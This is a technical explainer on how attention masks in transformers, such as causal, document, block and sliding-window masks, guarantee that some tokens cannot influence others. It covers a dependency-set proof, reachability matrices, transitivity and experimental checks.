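# Attention masks as guarantees that one token cannot influence another

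## What is an attention mask, and what does it mean for one token to have no influence on another?

An attention mask is a table that sets which positions in a sequence each position may read inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The best-known example is the causal mask, which keeps every position from reading the positions after it. Developers use it to train a model to predict the next word without exposing that word in advance. Other masks prevent reading between unrelated documents or hide filler. In all these uses, developers want to be certain that one part of the input had no effect on some part of the output, whatever the network has learned.

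The idea is older than the transformer. In *MADE*, Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015) built a network to predict each number in a list from the numbers before it. They started from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which can score perfectly by copying every number. To prevent this, they multiplied chosen connections by zero, so that no computational path ran from a number to its own prediction. Training cannot restore a connection that the mask sets to zero. Transformers usually mask attention scores rather than connection weights, but the same reasoning applies.

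### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each at a numbered position. In the version given in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), the starting vector at a position is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position number (its position id). The network then carries one vector per position through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more, and describes each position's vector as a stream running up through them. Every component computes a result from the stream and adds it back in. This addition is called the residual connection, and the stream is called the residual stream.

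Each layer has two main components. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes this network as acting on "each position separately and identically". An operation is position-wise if it computes each position's result from that position alone. Layer normalization, which rescales a vector to keep its numbers in a workable range, is also position-wise. Despite its name, it acts on the vector of a single token and not on a whole layer, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

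Attention is therefore the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions. In *ADAPT*, Dramko, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this point about a model whose tokens are the atoms of a silicon crystal. Some real models have other such operations, which can carry information between tokens even when the mask correctly blocks attention between them.

Hardware runs most efficiently when it processes many sequences at once, in a group called a batch. For training, Vaswani and colleagues grouped sentences of similar length into batches of roughly 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. Two practices come from trying to fill batches well.

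Padding adds filler tokens so that sequences of unequal length fit in one rectangular array. The filler carries no meaning, so a mask normally keeps real tokens from attending to it.

Packing joins several documents into one training sequence, which wastes less computation on padding. A document mask then allows each token to attend only to tokens in its own document.

### The attention formula with a mask

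Attention multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the query represents the position that is gathering information, the key represents a position that might supply some, and the value is the content that position would supply. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each. The division keeps scores from growing with $d_k$.

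A function called softmax then turns the scores of one query into weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for that query is the weighted average of the values.

The mask enters as a table $M$, added to the scores before softmax. Both *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and Li and Guo (2026), in *Hasse Diagrams for Attention*, give the formula in this form:

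$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row. The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 if the query at position $i$ may attend to the key at position $j$, and $-\infty$ if it may not. Adding 0 leaves a score unchanged, while adding $-\infty$ makes it $-\infty$. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the masked key gets a weight of exactly zero.

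It is easier to see what has happened when the formula covers a single query. Write $A(i)$ for the set of positions that $i$ may read, $s_{ij}$ for the score and $v_j$ for the value. As long as $A(i)$ contains at least one position, the output is

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in A(i)} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \in A(i)} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The forbidden positions no longer appear in the numerator or denominator of the fraction. If a forbidden score remained in the denominator, it would still change the weights on the allowed positions, which is why masks applied after softmax can fail.

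A layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer. The mask has to apply in every head, because a single unmasked head is enough to let information pass between tokens that the mask is meant to separate.

### Three tokens, worked by hand

Suppose a sequence has three tokens, and the query at position 2 has scores of 2, 1 and 3 against the three keys after the division. A causal mask lets position 2 read only positions 1 and 2, so the third score becomes $-\infty$. The exponentials are $e^2 \approx 7.389$, $e^1 \approx 2.718$ and 0, and their sum is 10.107. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.

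Suppose we replace the third token with one whose key fits the query far better, so that the third score rises from 3 to 30. The mask turns 30 into $-\infty$, just as it did 3. The first two scores don't change, because they depend only on the tokens at positions 1 and 2. The table shows the result with and without the mask when the values at the three positions are the single numbers 10, 20 and 50.

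| Third score | Mask | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Output at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | causal | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 12.69 |
| 30 | causal | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 12.69 |
| 3 | none | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 37.51 |
| 30 | none | below 0.000000000001 | below 0.000000000001 | almost 1 | almost 50 |

Changing the third token would normally change its value as well as its key. The new value makes no difference either, because the mask gives it a weight of zero. More generally, Phuong and Hutter state that in a single causal attention layer, the outputs at positions 1 to $t$ depend only on the inputs at positions 1 to $t$.

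### A definition of no influence

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the input tokens and $f_i(x)$ the output at position $i$. Let $S$ be the set of positions on which that output may depend. The tokens outside $S$ have no influence on the output at $i$ if

$$f_i(x) = f_i(x') \quad \text{for every two inputs } x, x' \text{ that agree on all positions in } S.$$

A pair of sentences that Jurafsky and Martin use for another purpose shows what this requires. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word is "wide" instead, "it" refers to the road. The sentences are identical up to the last word, so if a causal mask blocks all influence from later tokens throughout the network, the vector at "it" is identical in both and cannot reflect which reading is correct. Only the positions from the last word onward can reflect that.

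The definition requires equality for every pair of inputs, including nonsense text that no user would type. It compares inputs of the same length, with the same position ids and the same weights, so it concerns content influence, which is the effect of what a token is. Deleting the third token would change how many tokens the computer processes. Any effect of that is shape influence, which the definition leaves open. The definition also doesn't cover training, where a later token in a text can help change the weights, and new weights change every output.

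In an ordinary transformer, the set $S$ must also contain $i$ itself. Even if a mask stops a position from attending to itself, the residual connection still carries that position's vector to the next layer, so Li and Guo count every position as connected to itself.

A single token $j$ has no influence on the output at $i$ if changing $x_j$ alone never changes $f_i(x)$. If this holds for every token outside $S$, then changing them all together doesn't change the output either, because one can turn $x$ into $x'$ by swapping those tokens one at a time, and the output stays the same at every step.

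The definition compares two runs, so a single run cannot show that it is met. Computer security has an established property of the same kind, called noninterference, which requires the outputs an ordinary user can see to be identical whatever the secret inputs are. Here too, someone who watches one execution, however closely, cannot tell whether a different secret would have changed those outputs.

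The strongest form of the claim is that one token cannot influence another whatever the network's weights are. This is a structural guarantee because it follows from how the network's parts are connected, so it holds before training and after any training or fine-tuning.

### Small weights and learned habits

A very small attention weight differs from a masked one because another input may raise it. In the three-token example without a mask, if the third score is −10, the third weight is about 0.0000045, which is too small to see on a plot. If the third token is replaced with the one whose score is 30, the weight rises to almost 1. In exact arithmetic, softmax with finite scores never produces a true zero, so every unmasked token keeps some weight.

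Small weights can still be useful evidence for an approximation. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) concerns language models that fill in several blanked-out tokens at once, which is safe only if those tokens hardly depend on one another. The paper argues that if a position gives negligible attention to a set of positions, it also gives negligible attention to any part of that set, because attention weights are never negative. This is correct, but it only limits the size of the influence and doesn't show that there is none.

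Large weights do not reliably indicate large influence either. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models on a range of language tasks and found that learned attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of each input's importance. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that the highest weight often had more impact than a lower one, but in many cases its impact was not large. Both studies predate today's language models, but the same limitation still applies because a weight measures only how much of a value enters an average, not what later computations do with it.

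A trained model may also ignore input that its attention mask allows it to read. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) examined models that search for information over many turns, and found that results from before the most recent turn received almost no attention. This helps explain why removing old results often did little harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them on another prompt or that a later version will ignore them at all.

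Learned weights can also, in principle, produce exact independence. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) constructs a transformer layer that ignores positions carrying a special marker symbol, by building the markers into each head's queries and keys. The content at those positions then has no effect on the layer's output at other positions, which satisfies the definition of no influence for that layer. Because this depends on the chosen parameters and further training could undo it, it is not a structural guarantee.

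### What a missing path proves, and an open one does not

If no path leads from token $j$ to the output at $i$, then $j$ has no influence on that output, but the existence of a path does not show that $j$ has any. For example, if the matrix that produces the values is all zeros, no information passes between positions, even when the mask lets every position read every other and the attention weights are large. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (Yang, 2026) makes a similar point about training, that learned parameters may leave an allowed path unused but cannot create one that the wiring lacks.

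Yang's experiments include a check of this. One of the models, with about 205 million parameters, restricted attention to fixed blocks of 128 tokens in all 20 layers, so no information could pass from one block to the next. The test asked models to pick out a token supplied earlier in the text from four candidates. The questions came in groups of four, with each candidate being the right answer once. In 1,280 groups the supplied token was in an earlier block, and the model scored exactly 25%. The definition predicts this score, because an output that cannot depend on the supplied token favors the same candidate all four times and is right once. The supplied token also raised the log-probability of the correct answer by less than $10^{-8}$, which is effectively zero.

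A comparison model with ordinary causal attention had an open path to the supplied token in every question, but it answered only 69.84% of the questions correctly.

A mask entry of $-\infty$ removes a direct connection in one layer, but information may still arrive through a third position. *CASE* (2026), a paper on whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, masks the answer tokens so that they cannot attend to the instruction in any layer or head. The reasoning tokens in between can still attend to the instruction, and the answer tokens can attend to the reasoning. The paper's proposition is therefore that the answer has no direct dependence on the instruction once the internal states at the reasoning tokens are fixed. If the instruction changes and those states change with it, the answer may well change too. Whether a token has any path to an output depends on all the layers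 together.

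## Why can masking single layers guarantee no influence through the whole network?

Together, the masks of all the layers determine which tokens could reach a given output, either directly or through other positions. No other token can influence that output, whatever the weights are. Yang proves this for masks of any shape, including masks that differ from layer to layer.

### The dependency set

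Write $A_\ell(i)$ for the set of positions that position $i$ may read in layer $\ell$, and $D_\ell(i)$ for the dependency set of position $i$ after $\ell$ layers. Before the first layer, the vector at a position depends only on its own token. Each layer then adds the dependency sets of all the positions that $i$ reads:

$$D_0(i) = \{i\}, \qquad D_{\ell+1}(i) = D_\ell(i) \cup \bigcup_{j \in A_{\ell+1}(i)} D_\ell(j)$$

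The first term, $D_\ell(i)$, accounts for the residual connection, which carries position $i$'s own vector forward. The union adds every position in $D_\ell(j)$ for each $j$ that $i$ attends to, because the vector $i$ receives from $j$ may already contain information from all of them.

In the earlier prompt, the answer may attend to the reasoning but not to the instruction. After one layer, the dependency set of an answer token contains the reasoning tokens but not the instruction. In the second layer, the answer token attends to reasoning vectors that already contain information from the instruction, so the instruction enters the set.

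The recursion predates Yang's paper. Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020) used almost the same recursion in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* to study what transformers can compute when each token attends to only a few others. Their version has no separate term for the position itself because they assume every token attends to itself.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that if two inputs agree on every position in $D_\ell(i)$, then the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is identical for both inputs.

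The proof is by induction, which means showing that the statement holds before the first layer and that, if it holds before a layer, it also holds after that layer.

Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ depends only on $i$ and the token there. Two inputs that agree on $D_0(i) = \{i\}$ have the same token at $i$, so they produce the same vector at that position.

Now suppose the statement holds for every position after layer $\ell$, and take two inputs that agree on $D_{\ell+1}(i)$. This set contains $D_\ell(i)$, as well as $D_\ell(j)$ for every position $j$ that $i$ reads in layer $\ell+1$. So after layer $\ell$, the two inputs give the same vector at $i$ and at each of those positions.

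In layer $\ell+1$, the query at $i$ is the same in both runs, and so are the keys and values at all the positions that $i$ may read. The forbidden positions drop out of both the numerator and the denominator of the attention formula, so attention produces the same result at $i$ in both runs. The residual connection adds this result to the vector at $i$ from layer $\ell$, which is also the same in both runs. The feed-forward network and normalization use only the vector at $i$, so the vector at $i$ after layer $\ell+1$ is the same for both inputs, which completes the proof.

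The final step from a vector to a prediction, such as a probability for each possible next word, is also position-wise. Therefore, in a network with $L$ layers, no token outside $D_L(i)$ can affect the output at $i$, so $D_L(i)$ can serve as the set $S$ in the definition of no influence. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so the guarantee holds whatever their values are.

### What the proof assumes

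The proof relies on five assumptions. When a mask fails to protect as its designers expected, at least one assumption is usually false.

- The starting vector at a position depends only on the token there and on a fixed position number. If changing one token also changes the position numbers of others, the two runs can differ from the start, before any attention takes place.

- Every operation outside attention is position-wise. The theorem accounts only for information that moves through attention, so any other operation that combines positions opens a path that the dependency set leaves out. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, stress that hiding later tokens from earlier positions is a property of the whole computation and not of any one operation in it.

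- The mask does not depend on forbidden content. Some layers choose which keys to read by comparing many candidates, and if forbidden tokens take part in the comparison, one of them can push an allowed token off the list. A mask may still depend on content that stays the same in both runs. A program may, for example, build a document mask from the markers that separate documents, and the theorem then covers any change that leaves the markers alone.

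- Masked weights are exactly zero, and the values they multiply are finite. Many programs compute with the forbidden values anyway and rely on the zero weights to cancel them. Zero times any finite number is zero, but in computer arithmetic zero times infinity gives an invalid result, which then spreads through the sum. Each position also needs at least one position to read, since otherwise the denominator in the attention formula is zero.

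- The two runs share any randomness. During training, many networks set randomly chosen numbers to zero, a technique called dropout. Two runs with different random choices can produce different outputs even for the same text, and the difference then has nothing to do with the mask.

The requirement of exact zeros excludes some mechanisms that people would naturally call masks. *Mask2Cause* (2026), a method for finding which measured quantities help predict which others, learns a table of gates between 0 and 1 that control attention between the quantities. The mask adds the logarithm of these gates to the attention scores, with a small positive floor for numerical reasons. Because of the floor, even a fully closed gate lowers the score by only a finite amount, so the attention weight may be tiny but is not zero. The theorem would apply only if the program replaced such gates with hard zeros.

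### The same result as matrix multiplication

Following the recursion by hand soon becomes tedious. Li and Guo express it with matrices of zeros and ones, which a computer can multiply quickly.

For each layer $\ell$, let $B_\ell$ be a square matrix with one row and one column per position. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if position $i$ may read position $j$ in at least one head. The entries on the diagonal are all 1, because the residual connection links every position to itself. For a network of $L$ layers, the reachability matrix is

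$$R^{(L)} = B_L \times B_{L-1} \times \cdots \times B_1$$

The Boolean product used here works like ordinary matrix multiplication, except that "and" replaces multiplication and "or" replaces addition, so every entry stays 0 or 1. Row $i$ of the result has a 1 at exactly the positions in $D_L(i)$.

Take four tokens and a sliding window of two, which means that each position reads itself and the position just before it. Every layer has the same matrix $B$, and squaring it gives the result for two layers:

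$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B \times B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mask forbids position 3 from reading position 1, so the entry in row 3 and column 1 of $B$ is 0. In the square, that entry is 1. To calculate it, one goes through the four positions that could act as a stepping stone:

$$(B_{31} \wedge B_{11}) \vee (B_{32} \wedge B_{21}) \vee (B_{33} \wedge B_{31}) \vee (B_{34} \wedge B_{41}) = 0 \vee 1 \vee 0 \vee 0 = 1$$

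The term equal to 1 goes through position 2, which reads token 1 in the first layer and passes the information to position 3 in the second. Position 4 receives information from token 2 in the same way. Below the diagonal, only position 4 and token 1 are still unconnected after two layers. A third layer connects them, and the matrix is then the same as that of a causal mask. The entries above the diagonal remain 0 at any depth because no position reads a later one.

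The same method works from the middle of a network. Multiplying only the matrices of the layers after layer $\ell$ shows which of layer $\ell$'s output vectors can affect which of the network's outputs. Researchers who edit a vector inside a model can use this to find where the effects could appear.

### When the mask of one layer is enough

The square of a matrix can also equal the matrix itself. This happens when the mask is transitive, meaning that whenever $i$ may read $j$ and $j$ may read $k$, $i$ may also read $k$. Any information that could reach a token through an intermediate token could then also reach it directly, so further layers add nothing to the dependency sets. If every layer uses the same transitive mask, that mask fully describes which tokens can influence which outputs.

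The causal mask is transitive because if token A comes before B, and B comes before C, then A comes before C. A mask that lets tokens attend only to tokens in their own document is also transitive, because if A is in the same document as B, and B is in the same document as C, then all three are in the same document.

If the mask is not transitive, there are three positions such that $i$ may read $j$ and $j$ may read $k$, but $i may not read $k$. Token $k$ can then enter the dependency set of $i$ in two layers, through $j$. So when a mask is repeated over two or more layers, all its blocked connections guarantee no influence if and only if the mask is transitive. Checking transitivity takes one matrix multiplication.

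*Mask2Cause* shows why this matters for interpreting a mask. Direct causation is often not transitive. For example, rainfall may affect a river's level, and the river may affect a pump downstream, while the rain has no direct effect on the pump. Even if hard zeros replaced the soft gates, a two-layer model could still use rainfall to predict the pump's behavior, through its internal vector for the river. A closed gate between rain and pump would therefore not show that the prediction did not depend on the rain.

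A designer can prevent this indirect influence by also restricting the positions in between. *LEAP* (2026) does this for a language model that fills in many blanks at once. The method compares the model's ordinary prediction for a blank with its prediction when candidate words are present at other positions. The second prediction comes from an extra copy of the blank, which must not receive information from the candidates for its own position. If candidates could attend to one another, a candidate elsewhere could pass that information on even with the direct connection blocked. *LEAP* therefore lets each candidate attend only to the original sequence and itself, and prevents the original sequence from attending to any added position. The resulting mask is transitive, so the exclusion holds through all the layers.

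### Masks that differ between layers

Checking each mask for transitivity is not enough when the layers have different masks. Suppose a causal model with four tokens restricts attention to within the blocks {1, 2} and {3, 4} in its first layer, and within {1}, {2, 3} and {4} in its second. Both masks are transitive, and neither lets position 3 attend to position 1. But position 2 attends to position 1 in the first layer and position 3 attends to position 2 in the second, so token 1 can influence the output at position 3.

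The order of the layers also matters. If the two layers trade places, position 3 reads position 2 before position 2 has read anything, so token 1 no longer reaches position 3. Token 2 can now reach position 4 through position 3, which it could not do before. Some models deliberately shift the blocks between layers so that information spreads while each layer needs little computation. Yang's example is Swin, a transformer for images.

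A mixture of masks still provides a guarantee if a single transitive relation contains every connection that any layer allows, because no dependency set can then go beyond that relation. For example, many models use sliding windows in some layers and ordinary causal attention in others. All these connections point to the same or an earlier position, so later tokens cannot influence earlier outputs, regardless of the order of the layers.

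### How far windows and unrestricted layers reach

A sliding window looks like a limit on how far back a model can see, but the limit applies only to one layer. If the window covers $w$ positions, counting the current one, each layer extends the dependency set by up to $w-1$ positions to the left. After $L$ layers, Yang shows, the set is

$$D_L(i) = \{\max(1,\, i - L(w-1)), \dots, i\}$$

A model with 20 layers and a window of 128 tokens can therefore draw on tokens up to $20 \times 127 = 2{,}540$ positions back. A passage more than 128 tokens back may still influence the model's output. The mask only rules out influence from tokens more than 2,540 positions back, and that guarantee is as strict as for any other mask.

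A token's influence need not be small or fade exponentially with distance when it passes through many layers. In Yang's example, the window is two, and every layer replaces the number at each position with the average of that number and the one before it. After 200 layers, each path from a token 100 positions back carries a weight of only $2^{-200}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, but there are so many paths that their weights add up to about 0.056. Other weights could preserve the signal completely.

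Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved an even stronger effect for a simplified transformer consisting only of single-head attention. As the number of layers grows without limit and the weights stay bounded, the first token's share of the combined attention weight at every position approaches 100 percent. Smaller windows slow this down but do not prevent it. With a window of $w$ tokens, the last position in a sequence of $N$ tokens can draw on the first token only after $\lceil (N-1)/(w-1) \rceil$ layers, which is three layers in the four-token example above. The analysis leaves out the residual connections and feed-forward networks of real transformers, so it does not describe deployed models, but it does show that a token outside the window can have the largest influence.

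If every layer divides the text into blocks at the same places and lets tokens read only within their own block, information cannot cross a block boundary, however many layers the network has. A token just before a boundary cannot influence the token just after it, even though a window would connect these neighbors in one layer.

A single layer with unrestricted causal attention removes this isolation, wherever it is in the stack. In that layer, each position attends to all earlier positions, and each of those has at least its own token in its dependency set, so every position's dependency set then includes the whole text up to that point. Applying a block mask in only 19 of 20 layers therefore doesn't guarantee any separation.

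Information may still have to wait for an unrestricted layer to cross a block boundary. In one type of model that Yang studied, one unrestricted layer follows every three block-masked layers. A result that a position computes just after an unrestricted layer cannot reach another block until the next unrestricted layer, four layers later. Yang's proposed design lets the first half of each block read the last half of the block before it, which reduces the wait to one layer for tokens in those two halves.

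### Masks as partial orders

The reachability matrix for a deep network can be large and hard to interpret. Li and Guo show that if every layer has the same mask, the matrix always settles into a form one can draw as a simple diagram.

Adding a layer can turn a 0 in the reachability matrix into a 1, but never a 1 into a 0, because the residual connections preserve every existing path. The matrix has only $n^2$ entries for $n$ positions, so the changes must eventually stop. Once an extra layer changes nothing, later layers change nothing either. At most $n-1$ layers are needed, since the shortest path between two positions never visits a position twice.

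The relation in the final matrix is a preorder: every position reaches itself, and the relation is transitive even if the original mask was not. If two positions can reach each other, the mask cannot guarantee that either has no influence on the other. Li and Guo merge positions that can all reach one another into one group. Influence between groups can run in only one direction, without loops. The groups therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite order and others may have none.

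A Hasse diagram is the standard drawing of a partial order. It contains an arrow from one group to another only if no third group lies between them, so it omits connections that follow from other arrows. A token can influence an output only if both are in the same group or a chain of arrows leads from the token's group to the output's group.

For the causal mask, the diagram is a single chain of positions. If every position may read every other, all positions merge into one group and the diagram has one point. The window of two from the earlier example gives the same chain as the causal mask, so once such a model has enough layers for its text, its window guarantees no more than a causal mask would.

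Li and Guo use these diagrams to design masks, including one for training a model to generate a block of several tokens at a time. The training sequence contains the real text, divided into blocks, followed by groups of placeholder tokens. The first group reads the first real block and predicts the second, the next group reads the first two blocks and predicts the third, and so on. Real blocks never read placeholders, so in the diagram the real blocks form a chain and each group of placeholders is a side branch with no arrow leading back to the chain. The block a group predicts is always further along the chain than the blocks the group reads, so it cannot influence the prediction, however many layers the network has. The designer can see this from the diagram without checking each position.

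The framework assumes that every layer uses the same mask and that there are enough layers for the matrix to stop changing. A shallower network may have smaller dependency sets than the diagram suggests, but never larger ones, so any separation in the diagram still holds. For a model with several different masks, one can combine all their connections into one mask and draw its diagram. Separations in this diagram also hold, but it may include influence that is impossible in the real model because it ignores the order of the layers.

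### Whether the dependency set is larger than it needs to be

The theorem proves that tokens outside the dependency set have no influence. Every token inside the set can have influence under some choice of weights, at least without normalization. In one such choice, all queries are zero, so every position gives equal weight to everything it may read. Each head copies only the first number in each vector, and the feed-forward networks add nothing. Each layer then adds to a position's first number averages of the first numbers at the positions it may read. All the weights are positive, so contributions can't cancel out. The final number at position $i$ therefore includes a positive share from every token in $D_L(i)$, and changing the starting number of any one of them changes the output.

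A guarantee that relies on the mask alone cannot exclude any token in the dependency set, because any smaller set would be wrong for some weights.

Yun and colleagues studied masks that meet three conditions: every token attends to itself, every token can reach every other after a limited number of layers, and a chain of direct connections runs through all the tokens. They proved that, for text of a fixed length, transformers with such masks and enough layers can approximate any continuous function of the whole sequence as closely as one likes. Two attention heads per layer are sufficient. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) proves a related result that requires only enough attention layers for every token to reach every other, although the network may need many feed-forward layers.

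Yun and colleagues also use a two-token example to show why reachability is necessary. If the first token can attend only to itself, no weights let the model approximate a function whose first output depends on both tokens. Sparse masks thus restrict what a model can compute mainly by removing every path between some tokens. Designers of efficient models try to leave a path between every pair of tokens, but a guarantee of no influence requires that certain pairs have none.

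### The barrier in trained models

Yang's experiments include both cases. The model with fixed blocks of 128 tokens scored exactly 25% when the supplied word was in an earlier block than the question, but it was also tested with both in the same block. The test combined 15 distances between the word and the question with seven places in a block, and used 16 groups of four questions for each of the 105 combinations. In 80 combinations, the word was in an earlier block, which accounts for the 1,280 unreachable groups. A path existed in the other 400 groups. The model's accuracy over the whole test was 35.83%, which implies about 70% on these reachable groups. The model had clearly learned the task, and its accuracy fell to 25% only where the mask left no path.

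Yang repeated the comparison with two more tasks. In one, the model had to give the word from a sentence such as "The secret word is red", which Yang had inserted earlier in ordinary text. In the other, it had to give the color of an object belonging to a named person. The word was always at least 128 tokens before the question, so the two were never in the same block. Block-masked models with about 205 million and 352 million parameters both scored 25.00% on both tasks, and supplying the word gave the correct answer no measurable advantage.

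A model of the smaller size with sliding windows scored 25.19% when asked for the secret word. Its 20 layers provided paths to the word at seven of the 15 distances, up to 2,048 tokens, but it made almost no use of these paths. Its accuracy is therefore hard to distinguish from that of the block-masked model, although only the block mask guarantees that the word has no influence. Telling the two apart requires comparing their outputs when the word changes. Yang's evaluation program did this for the unreachable groups, checking that the scores for the candidate words changed by no more than 0.00001 when the supplied word changed.

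The chance-level result also depends on how Yang built the questions. Nothing the model could attend to hinted at the supplied word, whereas ordinary text often contains such hints. For example, a model might correctly guess that an earlier block mentioned Paris because the current block mentions the Eiffel Tower, even though the earlier word has no influence on that guess.

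## What do causal masks and other common mask patterns guarantee?

A causal mask lets position $i$ read positions 1 to $i$ in every layer. The mask is transitive, so $D_L(i) = \{1, \dots, i\}$ for any number of layers $L$. By the theorem, if two texts have the same first $i$ tokens, the network computes the same vectors at positions 1 to $i$ for both, in every layer. This property is called prefix invariance.

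Prefix invariance also holds for texts of different lengths. The attention formula for position $i$ has no terms for later positions, so in exact arithmetic it gives the same result whether the text stops at position $i$ or continues. The only condition is that the tokens up to $i$ keep the same position numbers, as they do when numbering begins at the start of the text.

### The triangular Jacobian

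One can also state the property with derivatives. A token cannot change by a small amount, but its starting vector can, and the proof of the theorem works for any starting vectors. Write $h_j$ for the starting vector at position $j$ and $f_i$ for the output at position $i$. The Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial f_i / \partial h_j$. Under a causal mask, changing $h_j$ has no effect on $f_i$ when $j$ comes after $i$, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. For three tokens:

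$$J = \begin{pmatrix} J_{11} & 0 & 0 \\ J_{21} & J_{22} & 0 \\ J_{31} & J_{32} & J_{33} \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of the Jacobian is a small matrix, because the vectors contain many numbers. The zero entries are zero for all weights and inputs, while the other entries depend on both. Each layer also has a lower triangular Jacobian. The chain rule multiplies these together, and a product of lower triangular matrices is lower triangular. This is the numerical counterpart of multiplying the matrices of zeros and ones.

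### One training pass, many predictions

A left-to-right language model gives a text a probability by multiplying one factor per token:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

During training, the output at position $i-1$ gives the conditional probability of token $i$. Prefix invariance ensures that this output is the same as if the text had stopped at position $i-1$. One pass over 1,001 tokens therefore gives 1,000 valid predictions. Without this guarantee, each prediction would need a separate pass with the later tokens removed.

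Li and Guo prove a precise version of this. They treat each prediction as a separate task whose input ends just before the target, and look for the smallest single computation that performs all the tasks. Positions in two tasks can share a computation if they hold the same token and everything they depend on matches. Under a causal mask, position $i$ meets this condition in every task that contains it, so the $n-1$ tasks merge into one chain of $n-1$ positions, which is ordinary causal training.

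If the target leaked into its own prediction, the product above would no longer be a probability. A model that could see each token while predicting it could give that token probability 1. Every possible text would then have probability 1, so the probabilities of just two texts would sum to 2, when they should sum to at most 1. The training loss would be very low, but the model would fail when generating text, because the next token does not exist yet.

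### Why cached keys and values stay correct

A model generates text one token at a time. In each layer, the key and value at position $j$ come from the vector at $j$, and prefix invariance means that no later token can change that vector. A program can therefore store the keys and values in a KV cache and compute only the new position at each step. With the cache, each head computes 1,000 scores to produce the output at position 1,000, instead of the 500,500 needed to recompute causal attention for the whole text.

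In bidirectional attention, every position attends to every other, so a new token changes the vectors at all the other positions in the first layer. The keys and values stored for those positions are then out of date from the second layer on and cannot be reused. *Block Diffusion* (Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) names this as one of the main limitations of diffusion language models, which start from a text of blanks and fill them in over several rounds.

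### Later losses still shape earlier vectors

Prefix invariance holds for fixed weights. During training, errors at later tokens change the weights, including the weights that the network uses at earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trace this effect by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the expected loss at position $j$, the training signal for the shared weights is

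$$\nabla_{\theta}\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train the computation at position $i$ to improve its own prediction, and the terms with $j > i$ train it to help with later predictions. Both kinds exist because the vector at $i$ can influence the output at $j$, so the loss at $j$ has a derivative with respect to the weights used at $i$.

A model might therefore learn to prepare information that is useful only later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, or whatever helps the current prediction may happen to help later ones too. To separate these explanations, they trained some models without the terms for $j > i$. In one artificial task, the answer at each position was the sum of a sine function of each of the ten preceding numbers. Computing each sine as soon as its number arrives helps with later predictions, although no prediction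 needs it yet. With ordinary training, a two-layer model reached a loss of 0.0074. Without the terms for $j > i$, the loss was 1.26, the same as for a model that always answers zero.

In ordinary language, they found much less pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but a noticeable amount in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the result depends on the task. In some tasks the model's internal computation mainly reflected the next few tokens, while in others it carried considerable information about tokens further ahead.

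All of this is consistent with prefix invariance. A vector may contain a good guess about the coming words, but the model computed that guess from the earlier words, so the vector stays the same however the text continues.

### Tokens, not characters

The guarantee applies to the sequence of tokens that enters the network. A tokenizer first splits the text into these tokens, and its choice of token can depend on later characters. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighboring pieces according to a learned list of rules.

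*You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that treats "tokens" as one token but splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". The two words share their first five letters, but their first tokens differ, so even the output at position 1 can differ. The mask has still worked correctly, because the two token sequences do not share a prefix.

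This matters for models that predict one byte at a time but also receive the tokenizer's boundaries. A boundary after "token" reveals that the next letter is not "s". The paper removes this leak by moving each boundary one byte to the right, so the model receives it only after predicting that letter.

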